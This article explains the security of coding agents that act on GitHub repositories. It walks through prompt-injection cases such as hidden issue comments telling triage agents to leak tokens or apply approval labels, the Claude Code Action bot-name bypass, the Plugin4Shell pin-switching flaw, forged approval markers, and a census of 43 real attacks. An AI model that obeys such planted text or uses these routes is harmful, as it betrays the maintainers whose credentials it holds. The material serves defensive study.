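# Safe operation of coding agents that read repository metadata and text and write commits

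## How coding agents read and change a repository

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading a software repository, calling tools such as a shell, a file editor or the hosting platform's interface, and reading the results until it has an answer or a change to deliver. On GitHub, a platform that hosts repositories and the discussion around them, such agents now sort bug reports, comment on proposed changes, run commands in automated jobs and write code. Many hold credentials that let them alter the repository, and most also read text written by strangers. The safety problem arises when the same program holds those credentials and reads that text.

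Coding agents are commonly set up to run in automated jobs on GitHub. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 for *GitInject* and found roughly 30,300 workflow files (definitions of automated jobs) that refer to the Claude Code Action, Anthropic's package for running its agent on the platform. About 2,200 files referred to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 to Google's. These counts are a rough measure of adoption, since a file that refers to an agent may rarely run it. They are a poor measure of exposure because they also don't show what permissions the agents have.

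The amount of text these agents might read is also growing fast. Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub over four months for their census of hidden text, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* The monthly total rose 55%, from 18.9 million in June 2026 to 29.4 million in September. Agents write some of this text. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) gathered 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents in *AIDev*, whose data end on 1 August 2025.

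### The repository and the platform around it

Git is an open source program that tracks changes in text files, and a repository is a project's folder together with the history of those files. A commit is a recorded change to one or more files, with a unique ID, a short message, and a record of who made the change and when. A branch is a parallel version of the project where people can work without changing the main one. Pushing sends commits to the platform's copy of the repository and requires write access. Merging applies the changes from one branch to another.

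People without write access can still contribute. GitHub defines a fork as a personal copy of someone else's repository, and a pull request as a proposed change that the repository's collaborators accept or reject. An issue is a suggestion, task or question about the project, and anyone can open one on a public repository. Issues and pull requests each have a discussion thread and can have labels, which are short tags for sorting. A review is a set of comments on a pull request that may also approve it or request further changes. Administrators can protect a branch so that nobody merges into it before the required tests pass or a reviewer approves.

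A workflow is an automated job that the platform runs when an event occurs, such as a new issue or a push. GitHub keeps workflows as files in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder. The job runs on a machine called the runner. On github.com, the runner is usually a new virtual machine that can copy the repository, install software and run commands.

The token is a credential that determines what the job may read and write. GitHub creates one for each job, limits it to the repository that contains the workflow, and lets it expire when the job finishes. A job can also hold other secrets, such as a password for publishing releases, which may remain valid much longer.

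For example, the maintainers of a public software library that reads configuration files might run a triage agent that labels new issues, a review agent that comments on pull requests, and a fixing agent that writes patches. An outsider (an account without write permission in the project) files an issue reporting that the library crashes when the configuration file is empty. The next day, the same account opens a pull request from a fork with a proposed fix. The agents read both the issue and the pull request before any maintainer has checked whether the report is honest or the fix is good.

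### One run, from the event to the write action

When the outsider submits the issue, GitHub registers an event. The library has a workflow for new issues, so GitHub starts a job on a fresh runner and gives the job a token. The job copies the repository onto the runner and launches the agent program.

The program first assembles a prompt, the text the model will process. The prompt includes the operator's instructions, for example to label every new issue as a bug, a question or a feature request. Many agents also load a project instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that holds standing guidance. The program then adds the issue, typically as raw source, which can include text that the rendered page does not show.

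The model then produces either a tool call or a reply, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Here it might request a search for older issues about empty files. The program runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again, so the prompt grows with each tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. More important for safety, every search result, file and error message joins the same prompt as the operator's instructions. An old issue by another outsider can therefore reach the agent without anyone choosing to show it.

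After two or three turns, the model outputs a request to add the label "bug". The program sends that request to GitHub with the token attached, and GitHub checks that the token permits labelling, then adds the label. This is a write action, meaning one that changes shared state, such as adding a label or comment, making a commit, merging, or publishing a release. GitHub's check covers the token's permissions but cannot account for which sentence in the prompt led to the request.

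The fixing agent's run is longer but has the same structure. A maintainer assigns it the issue, and it reads the code, edits files, runs tests, commits the result to a branch and opens a pull request. In an example from Li and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot agent submitted a patch for an issue, a human reviewer commented, and the agent responded with another commit. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, users can also set the agent to run on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new issue. If new issues trigger the agent, an outsider can start a run by opening an issue, without a maintainer assigning it.

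Coding agents differ in what they are allowed to do in a repository. When Copilot starts a new task, GitHub lets it push only to a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/`, and Copilot cannot approve or merge a pull request. A custom agent built to fix code has whatever limits its maintainers set.

To prevent endless loops, GitHub does not start new workflows for most events that a job causes with the standard token. If the library's fixing agent pushes a commit with this token, the tests that the maintainers configured to run on every push will not start. The pull request can then show no failed tests because no tests ran, which may mislead the maintainers.

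### Four kinds of agent

Nakibly and Babo sort the agents on GitHub into four classes by role. They use "coding agent" only for the class that implements changes. Because people also use that term for the whole family of agents, "fixing agent" is a clearer name for that class. "Workflow agent" is also clearer than their term "CI agent" (CI is continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each change).

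| Kind | What it reads | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Newly filed issues, and older ones when it looks for duplicates | Labels, priorities, duplicate marks |
| Review agent | The changed lines, description and metadata of a pull request | Comments and suggested changes; in some projects an approval or a request for changes |
| Workflow agent | Whatever its job supplies, such as test output, repository files or an issue | Anything its shell and token allow |
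| Fixing agent | Issues, pull requests and repository files | Files, commits, branches and new pull requests |

The table describes each agent's job, but an agent can have much more authority than its job requires. A triage agent that only adds labels may hold a token that can also push code, because whoever wrote the workflow never restricted it. It may also have shell access. Nakibly and Babo report that the agent that looks for duplicate issues in Google's Gemini CLI project had a shell, although finding duplicates seems to require only reading. The categories also overlap, since triage agents typically run inside workflows and a workflow agent may do reviews.

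Agents also differ in who writes the text they read. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory file that visitors and their agents read. The maintainers' own agents read issues, pull requests and comments, which anyone with an account can write. An attacker who wants to reach a privileged agent would sensibly start by writing one of these. The triage agent is the most accessible of the library's three agents because it runs on every new issue.

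### Prompt injection

Suppose the outsider's issue also contains, below the crash report, a note to the triage agent that claims a maintainer has already checked the issue and asks for a label marking it as approved. If the agent complies, this is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it processes as an instruction, against the interests of its operator or user. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a person directly tricks a model into producing something embarrassing. He argues that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem, when it is theirs.

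The weakness arises because a language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens (word fragments, not access credentials) and predicts what comes next. That sequence includes the operator's instructions, the instruction file, the issue and the search results. Program code may have assembled them from separate variables, but no mechanism inside the model enforces that separation.

In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless application passes them to the database, which executes them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the input as a value whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no such remedy and may never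 have one. Developers can mark the outsider's text with delimiters or train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. These measures make an attack harder, but they can't guarantee that the model will treat the text only as data, because it still processes the marks and the text in the same way.

Current models resist many attacks. When Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 attacks they had found on GitHub against five recent models, four of the models carried out none, and the smallest and fastest carried out eight, wholly or in part. This is encouraging for anyone who runs a strong model, but less so for triage, where cost pushes maintainers towards small ones. The test also let each model respond only once to fixed texts, whereas a real attacker can reword a failed attempt and file another issue. Willison argues that catching 95% of attacks, as some products advertise, is a failing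 grade against an adversary who can keep trying. This suggests that model resistance makes attacks less likely to succeed but cannot replace a permission check.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for part of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers gave the compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

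The compiler had permission to overwrite that file and used it on behalf of a user who did not. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the system that had licensed it, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a privileged program led to misuse its privileges by someone who lacks them.

The library's triage agent is in the compiler's position. The maintainers supply the token, the outsider supplies the text, and the resulting request reaches GitHub with only the token to authorise it. Hardy proposed giving the compiler a separate "capability" for each file, an object that both identifies the file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would write statistics with its own capability and debugging output with one the user provided, so the user could never pass along a right he lacked.

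That fix works because a programmer knows which party each line of the compiler acts for. When a model requests a label, both the operator's instruction and the outsider's sentence may have influenced the request, and nobody can reliably tell which one caused it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. He repeats a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

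The rule is attractive but strict. An outsider on GitHub can file an issue and comment on it but normally cannot label it, so a triage agent under the rule could not label issues either, even though maintainers run it to do that. In practice they will make exceptions, but the rule at least lets them see each exception as a power that outsiders may sometimes get to use.

### Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel

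Willison offers a way to check for the risk of data theft without judging the model. In June 2025 he named three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send private data out. If the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities, the theft fails, even if the model follows every malicious instruction it reads.

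His example is a GitHub connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give agents tools. The connector let an agent read public issues, which an attacker could have filed, read the user's private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data. Each function was useful by itself, and the user had installed all three together.

Even when a library's code is public, its runner holds a private token and perhaps the credentials for publishing a release. An attacker doesn't need a network connection to their own server to get these secrets out, because the agent can post them in a comment on a public issue, where anyone can read them. A triage agent with a shell, a secret in its environment and permission to comment has all three capabilities.

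The test covers only leaks. Getting a malicious pull request approved requires no private data. Isbarov and colleagues list such an approval among the possible results of prompt injection attacks, so their description of the three-part combination as the precondition for these attacks is too strong. If the library's review agent can approve changes, a line in the outsider's pull request description might be enough to obtain an approval. Removing secrets from the runner and closing off its network would not prevent this, because the agent would be using access that the maintainers gave it on purpose.

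## Which repository fields can be trusted, and for what

Before the library's maintainers let an agent act on an issue or pull request, they need to know which parts an outsider could have written. GitHub delivers each item as a set of named fields, such as title, author and labels. The title is as suspect as the description, because whoever opens the item writes both. Nakibly and Babo cite earlier demonstrations in which researchers extracted credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot agents using only pull request titles and issue comments.

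How far a field can be trusted depends partly on who sets it. GitHub fills in the account that posted a comment from the login, so that field is platform-attested. The author name in an unsigned Git commit is self-asserted, because the person making the commit chooses it. Even a platform-attested field supports only the fact that the platform checked, such as which account posted a comment, and not whether the comment is honest.

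The table below applies this to a public repository on GitHub. Triage access is a GitHub role that lets an account manage issues and labels but not push code.

| Input | Who can set it | Who vouches for it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit author name and email | Whoever makes the commit | Nobody | Giving credit, never a permission |
| Commit date | Whoever makes the commit | Nobody | A rough order of events |
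| Commit signature | Whoever holds the signing key | GitHub, if the key belongs to a registered account | That this key signed exactly this commit |
| Commit hash | Git computes it from the content | Anyone can recompute it | Naming one exact version |
| Posting account | GitHub, from the login | GitHub | Looking up what the account may do |
| Author association | GitHub | GitHub | A first sorting of accounts, not proof of write access |
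| Title | The opener, or anyone with write access | Nobody | The same as any free text |
| Branch name | Whoever pushes the branch, including to a fork | Nobody | Finding the branch |
| File name | Whoever writes the commit | Nobody | Spotting changes to sensitive locations |
| Label | Accounts with triage access, issue templates, agents | GitHub records who applied it | Sorting; permission to start work only if a maintainer applied it |
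| Review state | Any account, unless administrators restrict it | GitHub records the reviewer and the commit | A merge, if the reviewer has write access and saw the latest commit |
| Check result | Workflows, apps, accounts that can push | GitHub records the source | That a particular job ended this way on this commit |
| Star count | Any account | GitHub counts the stars | Little beyond a rough idea of popularity |
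| Template text | Maintainers write it; the opener can alter it | Nobody, once it is in an item | Nothing until it matches the project's template file |
| Instruction file, default branch | Whoever can merge | The project's own review | Guidance for the agent |
| Instruction file, unmerged branch | Whoever pushed the branch | Nobody | A proposed change for a person to review |

### Author names and signatures in Git

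Git records two people for each commit, the author who wrote the change and the committer who recorded it. It takes both names, email addresses and dates from the machine where the commit is made, and checks none of them. Git lets users set these fields because maintainers often apply other people's patches and want to credit the real writer. An outsider can therefore enter the lead maintainer's name and email address and date the commit to last year.

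GitHub can make the false name more convincing, because it matches the email address in a commit to an account and shows that account's name and picture beside the commit. The pull request page still shows which account opened the request, but an agent that reads the history with Git commands sees only the names that committers supplied. The library's fixing agent, which works in a local copy, may therefore have worse evidence of authorship than the triage agent, which reads through GitHub's interface.

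A signature gives stronger evidence. The signer uses a private key to sign the commit's whole record, which includes the message, the names and dates, the hash of the previous commit and a hash covering all the files. If anyone changes any of these, the signature no longer matches. GitHub marks the commit "Verified" when the signature matches a key registered to the committer's account.

That badge is easy to overread:

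- The signer can still name somebody else as author. GitHub downgrades the badge to "Partially verified" only if the named person has turned on a setting called vigilant mode.
- The signer also chooses the date.
- The outsider can register a key and get the same badge as a maintainer. GitHub even signs commits made in its web editor with its own key, so the outsider may not need one.
- A thief or an agent may hold the key. (Agents can sign their own commits, which helps maintainers trace them later.)

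A signed commit can still be malicious, so a signature is not evidence that the content is safe. Signatures are most useful for catching impersonation. If the lead maintainer signs every commit, an unsigned one under that name is suspicious. An unsigned commit from a stranger means very little, because many honest contributors never sign.

### Author association and the Claude Code Action flaw

A field on each GitHub issue, pull request and comment identifies its author as an owner, an organisation member, a collaborator, a contributor (someone with an earlier commit in the repository) or an account with no association. Workflows often use this field because it comes with the event, without a further query.

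The field does not reliably show who has write access. GitHub reports an organisation member as a contributor when the membership is private, so Nakibly and Babo had to check contributors against the commit history to identify project leads. A workflow that accepts only members would ignore a maintainer whose membership is private. Accepting contributors as well would admit anyone who has had even a spelling correction merged. The field can also overstate access, since an organisation member may have only read access to the repository. It is safer to query GitHub for the account's current permission on the repository.

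By default, Anthropic's Claude Code Action required the account triggering it to have write access, but an exception defeated the check. RyotaK (2026) reported in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the checking function first looked at the account's name and, if it ended in "[bot]", let the account through without further checks. GitHub gives that ending to GitHub Apps, programs that act on the platform under their own identity.

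Anyone can register a GitHub App, install it on their own repository and use it to open issues on any public repository, even one that has never installed it. The exception therefore seems reasonable only for Apps that a repository's administrators have chosen to install. GitHub's field correctly identified the actor as an App, but it was a mistake to infer from this that the maintainers trusted it.

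An outsider could therefore send text to an agent that was meant to read only trusted input. This was serious because the App behind the action could write code, issues, pull requests and workflow files by default. RyotaK worked through the attack on Anthropic's own triage workflow. An issue description written to look like an error message led the agent to read the credentials in its environment and write them into the public issue. An attacker could exchange those credentials for a token that could push code. The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it.

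The vulnerability was in agent mode, where the workflow supplies a fixed prompt. In tag mode, where the agent responds to a mention, the action also checked with GitHub whether the actor was a human user. Anthropic added this check to agent mode on 16 January 2026, four days after RyotaK's report. According to The Hacker News (2026), further hardening followed through the spring, and version 1.0.94 contains all the fixes. Anthropic rated the issues 7.8 on the ten-point CVSS severity scale. RyotaK identifies the fix by version and commit but gives no CVE number, the catalogue entry that many automatic scanners look for, so maintainers should check which version their workflows use.

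Updating does not help a project that has turned the account check off. Anthropic's example triage workflow used a setting that let any user trigger the agent. Anthropic's security documentation described this setting as risky, but many repositories copied the example. RyotaK says attackers were exploiting variants of this misconfiguration before the report came out. The triage agent has to read outsiders' issues, so the library may well need the setting. In that case the check gives no protection, and the maintainers have to limit what the agent can do.

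### Labels, reviews, checks and stars

A label is only as trustworthy as the account that applied it. People need triage access to add one by hand, but an issue template can attach a label to every issue opened with it, and the library's triage agent also adds labels. If the maintainers tell the fixing agent to start work on anything labelled "approved", the outsider could start it by getting the triage agent to apply that label. GitHub records which account applied each label, so the workflow can also require that the account belong to a maintainer.

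Reviews have a similar weakness, because any account can normally submit an approving review on a public repository. GitHub does not count the review towards a protected branch's required approvals unless the reviewer has write access, but it still appears in the data with the state "approved", so an agent that checks only the state can't distinguish it from an approval that counts. An approval also applies to a particular commit, but it stays in place when the author pushes more code unless the maintainers have set GitHub to dismiss stale approvals.

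Some projects record approvals in markers, which are short pieces of text that a project's agents and tools use to pass information to one another. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers, across 10 projects, that recorded an approval or a bypassed check. A marker may look like a structured field, but anyone who can comment can write the same characters, so the platform's own review record is much better evidence of approval.

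A passed check shows that a job succeeded on a given commit, but the outsider who opened the pull request may have influenced the job. For the usual pull request event, GitHub runs the workflow with the pull request's changes applied, so the outsider can weaken a test or rewrite the job that runs it. GitHub also reports a job skipped by a condition as a success. Before relying on a green result, maintainers should see whether the pull request changes the tests or workflow files.

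Stars are the weakest of these signals. Nakibly and Babo describe an account that filed the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories. The issue required any agent that took on the work to star all of the account's repositories first, and to follow the account. An agent that chose software by star count could rely on stars that other agents gave for this reason.

### Text that changes, and text that stays

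GitHub copies a project's issue or pull request template into each new item, so the template's text appears under the name of whoever opened the item. An outsider's pull request may therefore contain an instruction to agents that the project's maintainers wrote. This can mislead classifiers, and 60% of the findings that Nakibly and Babo's classifiers had confirmed consisted entirely of template text.

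They identified these passages by comparing them with every version of the template files since August 2025. They accepted close matches, which is sensible for counting, but an agent that gives template text extra trust should require an exact match with the project's file, because an outsider can add a sentence to the template before submitting it.

Issue text can also change after a maintainer has read it. The person who opened the issue and anyone with write access can edit it at any time. GitHub keeps the earlier versions, but an agent that requests the issue normally gets the current text. Suppose a maintainer reads the crash report, finds nothing wrong and assigns the fixing agent. If the outsider edits the report before the agent fetches it, the agent works from text no maintainer has approved.

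RyotaK describes a worse case that begins with a triage workflow open to everyone. The attacker steals the workflow's token, which can write to issues, and uses it to edit a trusted user's issue. GitHub still correctly lists the poster as an account with write access, but the text is now the attacker's. Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the event that started the run.

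Comparing the time of an issue edit with the time of the triggering event leaves a small gap. An outsider might edit the issue after the maintainer has loaded the page but before the maintainer starts the agent. The comparison will not catch this edit, because it comes before the triggering event. The maintainers could close the gap by having the workflow show them the exact text it will use and ask for confirmation. The problem is easier to solve for code, because a maintainer can approve one commit hash and the workflow can refuse any other.

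Closing a suspicious issue changes only its status. The text remains on the page and in search results, and an agent looking for duplicates will often read closed issues. Hiding a comment collapses it for human readers, but GitHub's API still returns the text. To keep an agent from reading it, maintainers need to delete the text or make their workflow filter it out.

### Names, hashes and Plugin4Shell

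A branch name can cause harm even if it doesn't trick the model. The security company BeyondTrust found that OpenAI's coding agent put branch names into shell commands without cleaning them, so the shell would run any command hidden in the name. Expert Insights' *AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your GitHub Tokens* reports that the tests sent GitHub tokens to an outside server, and that OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Programs that handle branch or file names for an agent should pass them on only as data.

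A commit hash looks much safer because Git computes it from the commit's content. Software projects therefore use hashes for pinning, recording the exact version that someone has reviewed and installing only that one. Pinning matters for agent plugins, which are add-ons that can contain instructions, commands and code. Red Hat (2026) warns that a user who installs a plugin without a pin gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment, including a malicious commit that is there only briefly.

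In September 2026 the security company AIR reported that pinning had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. As AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains, each agent asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked which commit it had received. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot the attack exploited an ambiguity in Git:

1. A marketplace, which is a catalogue of plugins, reviews a plugin and pins its commit hash.
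2. Whoever controls the plugin's repository creates a branch whose name is that same 40-character hash, puts different code on it and makes it the default branch.
3. The agent copies the repository and asks Git to check out the hash. Git finds both a branch and a commit that fit the request, and prefers the branch.
4. The agent installs the different code and reports the pinned version.

Gemini CLI had a variant of the problem. It fetched the correct commit and then checked out FETCH_HEAD, Git's temporary name for whatever it has just fetched. If the repository's default branch was also named FETCH_HEAD, Git checked out that branch instead. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix for every variant, which is to look up the commit present after the checkout and stop unless it matches the pinned one.

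The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim may not need to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when the marketplace moves the pin to a newly reviewed version, the switched code can reach existing installations.

The branch-name version of the attack also requires a Git host that allows branch names that look like full hashes. GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them, according to AIR, quoted in Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub made the same point in reply, and that the researchers answered that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere.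 This version of the attack should therefore fail against a project whose plugins all come from GitHub, but AIR says the restriction does not protect Gemini CLI.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. Google will not patch Gemini CLI, which it is retiring, and advises users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent.

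Users could easily have missed the fixes. In late September, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages. It found a line about verifying plugin checkouts in the Codex changelog, but no mention of the flaw in the Claude Code release notes, and no CVE number or vendor advisory. For Claude Code, the number of the fixed version therefore depends on AIR's report that Anthropic confirmed it. Digital Matters is a small site and AIR sells plugin security products, so neither is an ideal source, though OpenAI's changelog supports the central claim. AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem is doubtful, because three months earlier RyotaK had described a route into every project using Anthropic's action.

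Pinning is still worthwhile for plugins and for the actions that run agents, but it also preserves old mistakes. A library that had pinned the Claude Code Action to a version from December 2025 would have kept the "[bot]" exception until someone updated the pin. A valid hash also doesn't show that a project's maintainers merged the code, because GitHub can display a commit from a fork under the original project's address.

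### The outsider's pull request

The library's maintainers can now review the pull request from the fork. Its commit is unsigned and has the lead maintainer's name on it. According to the title, the pull request fixes the crash on empty configuration files. The triage agent has labeled it "bug", a second account has approved it, and the checks have passed. The pull request also edits AGENTS.md, adding an instruction for agents to skip the slow tests.

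The workflow should first check the posting account's permissions on GitHub. The account has no write permission, so the pull request comes from an outsider, even though the commit carries the lead maintainer's name. The mismatch is worth reporting to the maintainers, but it does not prove an attack, because the outsider may have copied one of the lead maintainer's old commits and kept the original author name.

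The review agent can then read the title, description and code as material to assess. It should load AGENTS.md from the default branch and treat the new line as a proposed change to the project's rules, because an agent that loads an instruction file may follow whatever it contains. The "bug" label can help someone find the pull request, but it is not an approval.

The second account also has no write permission, so its approval cannot support a merge. The value of the green checks depends on what the pull request changed. If the outsider changed only the code that reads configuration files, the existing tests ran as the maintainers wrote them. If the pull request also removed a test for malformed files, the passing result is much weaker evidence that the fix is safe.

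When a maintainer reads an outsider's patch and asks the fixing agent to add a missing test, the request should include the hash of the commit the maintainer read. After checkout, the workflow should confirm that it has that commit. If the outsider has pushed another change in the meantime, the hashes will differ, and the run should stop until the maintainer has read the new version.

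## How much AI-directed text is collaboration and how much is attack

Suppose the library's triage agent finds a note to AI agents inside an HTML comment in a new issue. GitHub keeps HTML comments in an issue's source but never displays them, so a maintainer would see an ordinary bug report. The note could be an attack or a message between a contributor's own tools. How suspicious the maintainers should be depends partly on how common each is.

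Nakibly and Babo conducted what they describe as the first large-scale census of AI-directed text on GitHub. Both work at Radware, a security company that would seem to benefit more from finding many attacks than few. They found 43 attacks in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. Most of the hidden notes to agents came from projects coordinating their own agents.

### How the census worked

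About 95.1 million of the items are the complete set of public issues and pull requests that people and programs opened from June to September 2026. The other 47.6 million come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, which extends the data back to August 2025 and adds comments and reviews. GH Archive has become patchy, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the complete set. Because comments come only from GH Archive, the census misses most of them.

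In a trial on one month of data, a search for suspicious phrases returned 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Most of these were ordinary English or text from people discussing or testing prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo instead searched for any text that GitHub does not display, then narrowed the results in stages.

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
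| Hidden text remains after a filter removes routine bot markers | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model flags the text as aimed at an AI agent | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| The text does not come entirely from the project's template | 5,251 |
| A human reviewer confirms the finding | 2,281 |

Reviewers checked each of the 5,251 remaining items on GitHub, along with the repository and sometimes its code. They defined an attack as text meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. This includes malicious instructions that a repository owner hides in a README for visitors' agents, but not ones planted to test the owner's own agent.

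For a project's own markers, the reviewers also required evidence that an AI model or an agent's tooling reads them. They dropped 526 markers that only conventional bots or automated checks read, and 502 for which they found no reader, so the count of coordination markers is conservative. The count of attacks is also a lower bound, because the reviewers never saw items that the two models had wrongly discarded, and because the census did not cover instructions in plain sight.

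### Four uses of hidden text

The 2,281 findings come from 435 repositories, or about 16 per million items. Two thirds of them, 1,519, are what Nakibly and Babo call first-party orchestration, in which a project uses hidden markers to direct its own agents. In the aidevops project, an agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden claim containing its name, the time and a random number. It waits eight seconds, reads the thread again, and leaves the issue alone if another agent claimed it first, so that the two don't both work on the same fix. Owners, members and other project insiders wrote the text in 94% of the orchestration findings.

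Another 374 findings steer what an agent writes. In a pull request to ForestAdmin's agent-nodejs, for example, the author, who reads only Mandarin, asks any AI reviewer to comment in Simplified Chinese. About 40% of this group set the language, tone or format of a team's AI reviews. Roughly 11% are plans written for an agent and deliberately hidden from human reviewers. These hidden plans are usually harmless, but they mean a person and an agent can review the same pull request from different text.

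A further 345 findings are restrictions on agents or requests that they identify themselves. The OpenHands projects put a hidden line in their pull request template telling agents not to edit the section reserved for a human, so that a person vouches for the testing. The line works only if the contributor's agent obeys it.

The remaining 43 are attacks. In one, an outsider filed a plausible report that Google's Gemini CLI crashes when an API key contains special characters. A hidden comment below it instructed the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy the job's token into a variable that a later step might print.

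The two-thirds share for orchestration is weak evidence about ordinary projects, because five projects account for 56% of that share and the median repository that uses orchestration has one star. Attacks make up 2% of the findings but appear in 32 of the 435 repositories, or 7%.

### Coordination is growing and attacks are not

The complete four-month set allows a fair comparison over time because its coverage did not change. The table shows the number of findings by the month the issue or pull request appeared.

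| Month in 2026 | New items (millions) | Coordinate own agents | Steer writing | Restrict agents | Attack | Findings per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 | 35 | 40 | 43 | 15 | 7.0 |
| July | 22.0 | 84 | 72 | 41 | 5 | 9.2 |
| August | 24.8 | 86 | 118 | 152 | 8 | 14.7 |
| September | 29.4 | 297 | 74 | 77 | 4 | 15.4 |

The overall rate more than doubled between June and September, almost entirely because coordination rose from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million. The other three uses together peaked in August and then returned to about 5 per million, roughly where they had started. Attacks show no upward trend. The account that demanded stars for its repositories filed eleven of the June attacks on a single day, and without them the monthly counts would be 4, 5, 8 and 4. Four months with only a handful of attacks each is too little data for a confident forecast.

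The growth in coordination still matters for security because outsiders can forge markers. A forged claim might make the library's fixing agent ignore an issue, which would be a nuisance. The 47 approval and bypass markers are more worrying, since a forged one might help get bad code merged. Of these, 28 follow a single tool's format, so one carelessly written program could expose several projects.

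It is unclear how many of the 47 an outsider could exploit, because a program that reads a marker can check who posted it, and Nakibly and Babo did not audit the programs for that check. They found no attack that copied a marker a project uses. In the nearest case, an attacker hid a note in an issue in Microsoft's agent-framework repository, using a format the attacker had invented. The note told the triage agent that someone had already reviewed the issue and that the agent should let it through.

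### What attackers want, and from whom

Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal secrets, which was the most common goal. Another 16 tried to get the agent to do an extra task for the attacker. One targeted Kings_Herald, a small game bot whose owner has a coding agent implement users' feature requests. A user asked for a new command and added, in hidden text, that it should secretly award him a million points. The attack required no technical exploit because the agent's normal job was to build what users asked for. The other eight attacks tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example by having it apply a label that would let the issue through.

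Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues, which a triage agent reads first. In 24 attacks, the attacker addressed a particular agent that the project runs: a triage agent in 17, a workflow agent in five and a review agent in two. In nine attacks, the attacker named the target agent's real tools or output fields, and so had evidently read the project's workflow files.

Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an instruction ran. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because such services can receive real secrets and the victim cannot tell a researcher's test from a real attack. The median account age was 2.8 years among the 35 attacks whose accounts still existed, so blocking new accounts would have stopped few of them.

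On 10 November 2026, the hidden text of 34 attacks was still online and intact, and only one targeted project had removed the item containing the attack.

### The base rate, worked through

If the library receives 1,000 issues, pull requests and comments a month, it gets 12,000 items a year. At the census average of one attack in 3.3 million items, the maintainers would see one about every 275 years.

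Gemini CLI had four between March and August 2026. The last of them is number 28,901 in the series that GitHub uses for a repository's issues and pull requests, so the project had received at most that many when the attack arrived. That works out to at least one attack in about 7,200 items, more than 400 times the average. (The series leaves out comments, but among issues and pull requests alone the average was still only one in 3.0 million.)

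The average therefore describes hardly any real project. Six large vendors, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, own the repositories that received 19 of the 43 attacks. Their projects are famous and were early to run AI triage in public, and the census can't separate the effects of fame and having an agent to attack. The library's maintainers should expect far fewer attacks than Gemini CLI, but they shouldn't assume the average will apply once they publish a workflow with a triage agent that holds a useful token. A low attack rate also doesn't measure the damage from a successful attack, which could include a stolen release credential.

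The stronger of the two screening models labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks. Reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels, and the other 987 were false alarms. Across the whole census, that is only about seven false alarms per million items, but the model correctly labelled only about 0.2 attacks per million, so it raised about 31 false alarms for every real attack it identified. It missed 11 of the 43 attacks, classing those 11 as attempts to steer an agent's writing.

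The same detector would do much better on Gemini CLI, where nearly every alarm would be real. At seven false alarms per million items, it would raise about 0.2 false alarms among 28,901 items, and by catching three quarters of attacks it would find three of the four. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a project about AI agents attracts people who quote attacks in honest bug reports, but it shows how much the share of real alarms depends on the repository.

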